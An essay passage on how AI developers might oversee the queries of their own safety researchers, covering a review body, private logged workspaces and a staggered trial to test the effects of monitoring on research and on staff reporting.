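Safety researchers could also sit on the body that judges difficult cases. They know which requests are routine in their field, and their presence might reassure colleagues that someone will understand an odd experiment. Thiel and colleagues recommend giving employees a say in when surveillance is appropriate, though their experiment didn't test this. Bernstein's factory study provides a little more evidence, since workers there experimented more when only their own team could see them.

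Researchers on the body may be too lenient with friends or too harsh with rivals. At a company with 30 safety researchers, everyone will know everyone. Members should withdraw from cases that involve their own team, and at least one member should come from outside research. Researchers on the body would also need to keep what they read confidential, because a colleague's abandoned ideas are valuable to a competitor inside the same company.

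*The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) describes organisations with otherwise open workplaces that created private zones where people could try things without having to justify them. An AI developer could similarly give its safety researchers a workspace whose logs are open to an independent reviewer but not to their managers. Like the factory curtain, this would give the researchers privacy from their managers, but the developer would still have a record of their queries.

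### How a developer could find out

None of the studies of restaurants, factories or web users tested these remedies on AI researchers, but a developer could do so with few resources. It could introduce review to its research teams in a random order over several months, much as the restaurants adopted their software at different times, and let half the teams register projects in advance. It could then compare how many unassigned subjects each team explored and how many flaws it found. An anonymous survey could ask how many tests people had decided not to run and why, since logs don't record those decisions.

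With only a dozen teams, the results would be about as uncertain as Bernstein's, so several developers would learn more by running the same trial and pooling their data. They should also measure whether staff report more or fewer concerns about colleagues, because a company that logs every query but no longer gets tips from staff could know less about its insiders than before.
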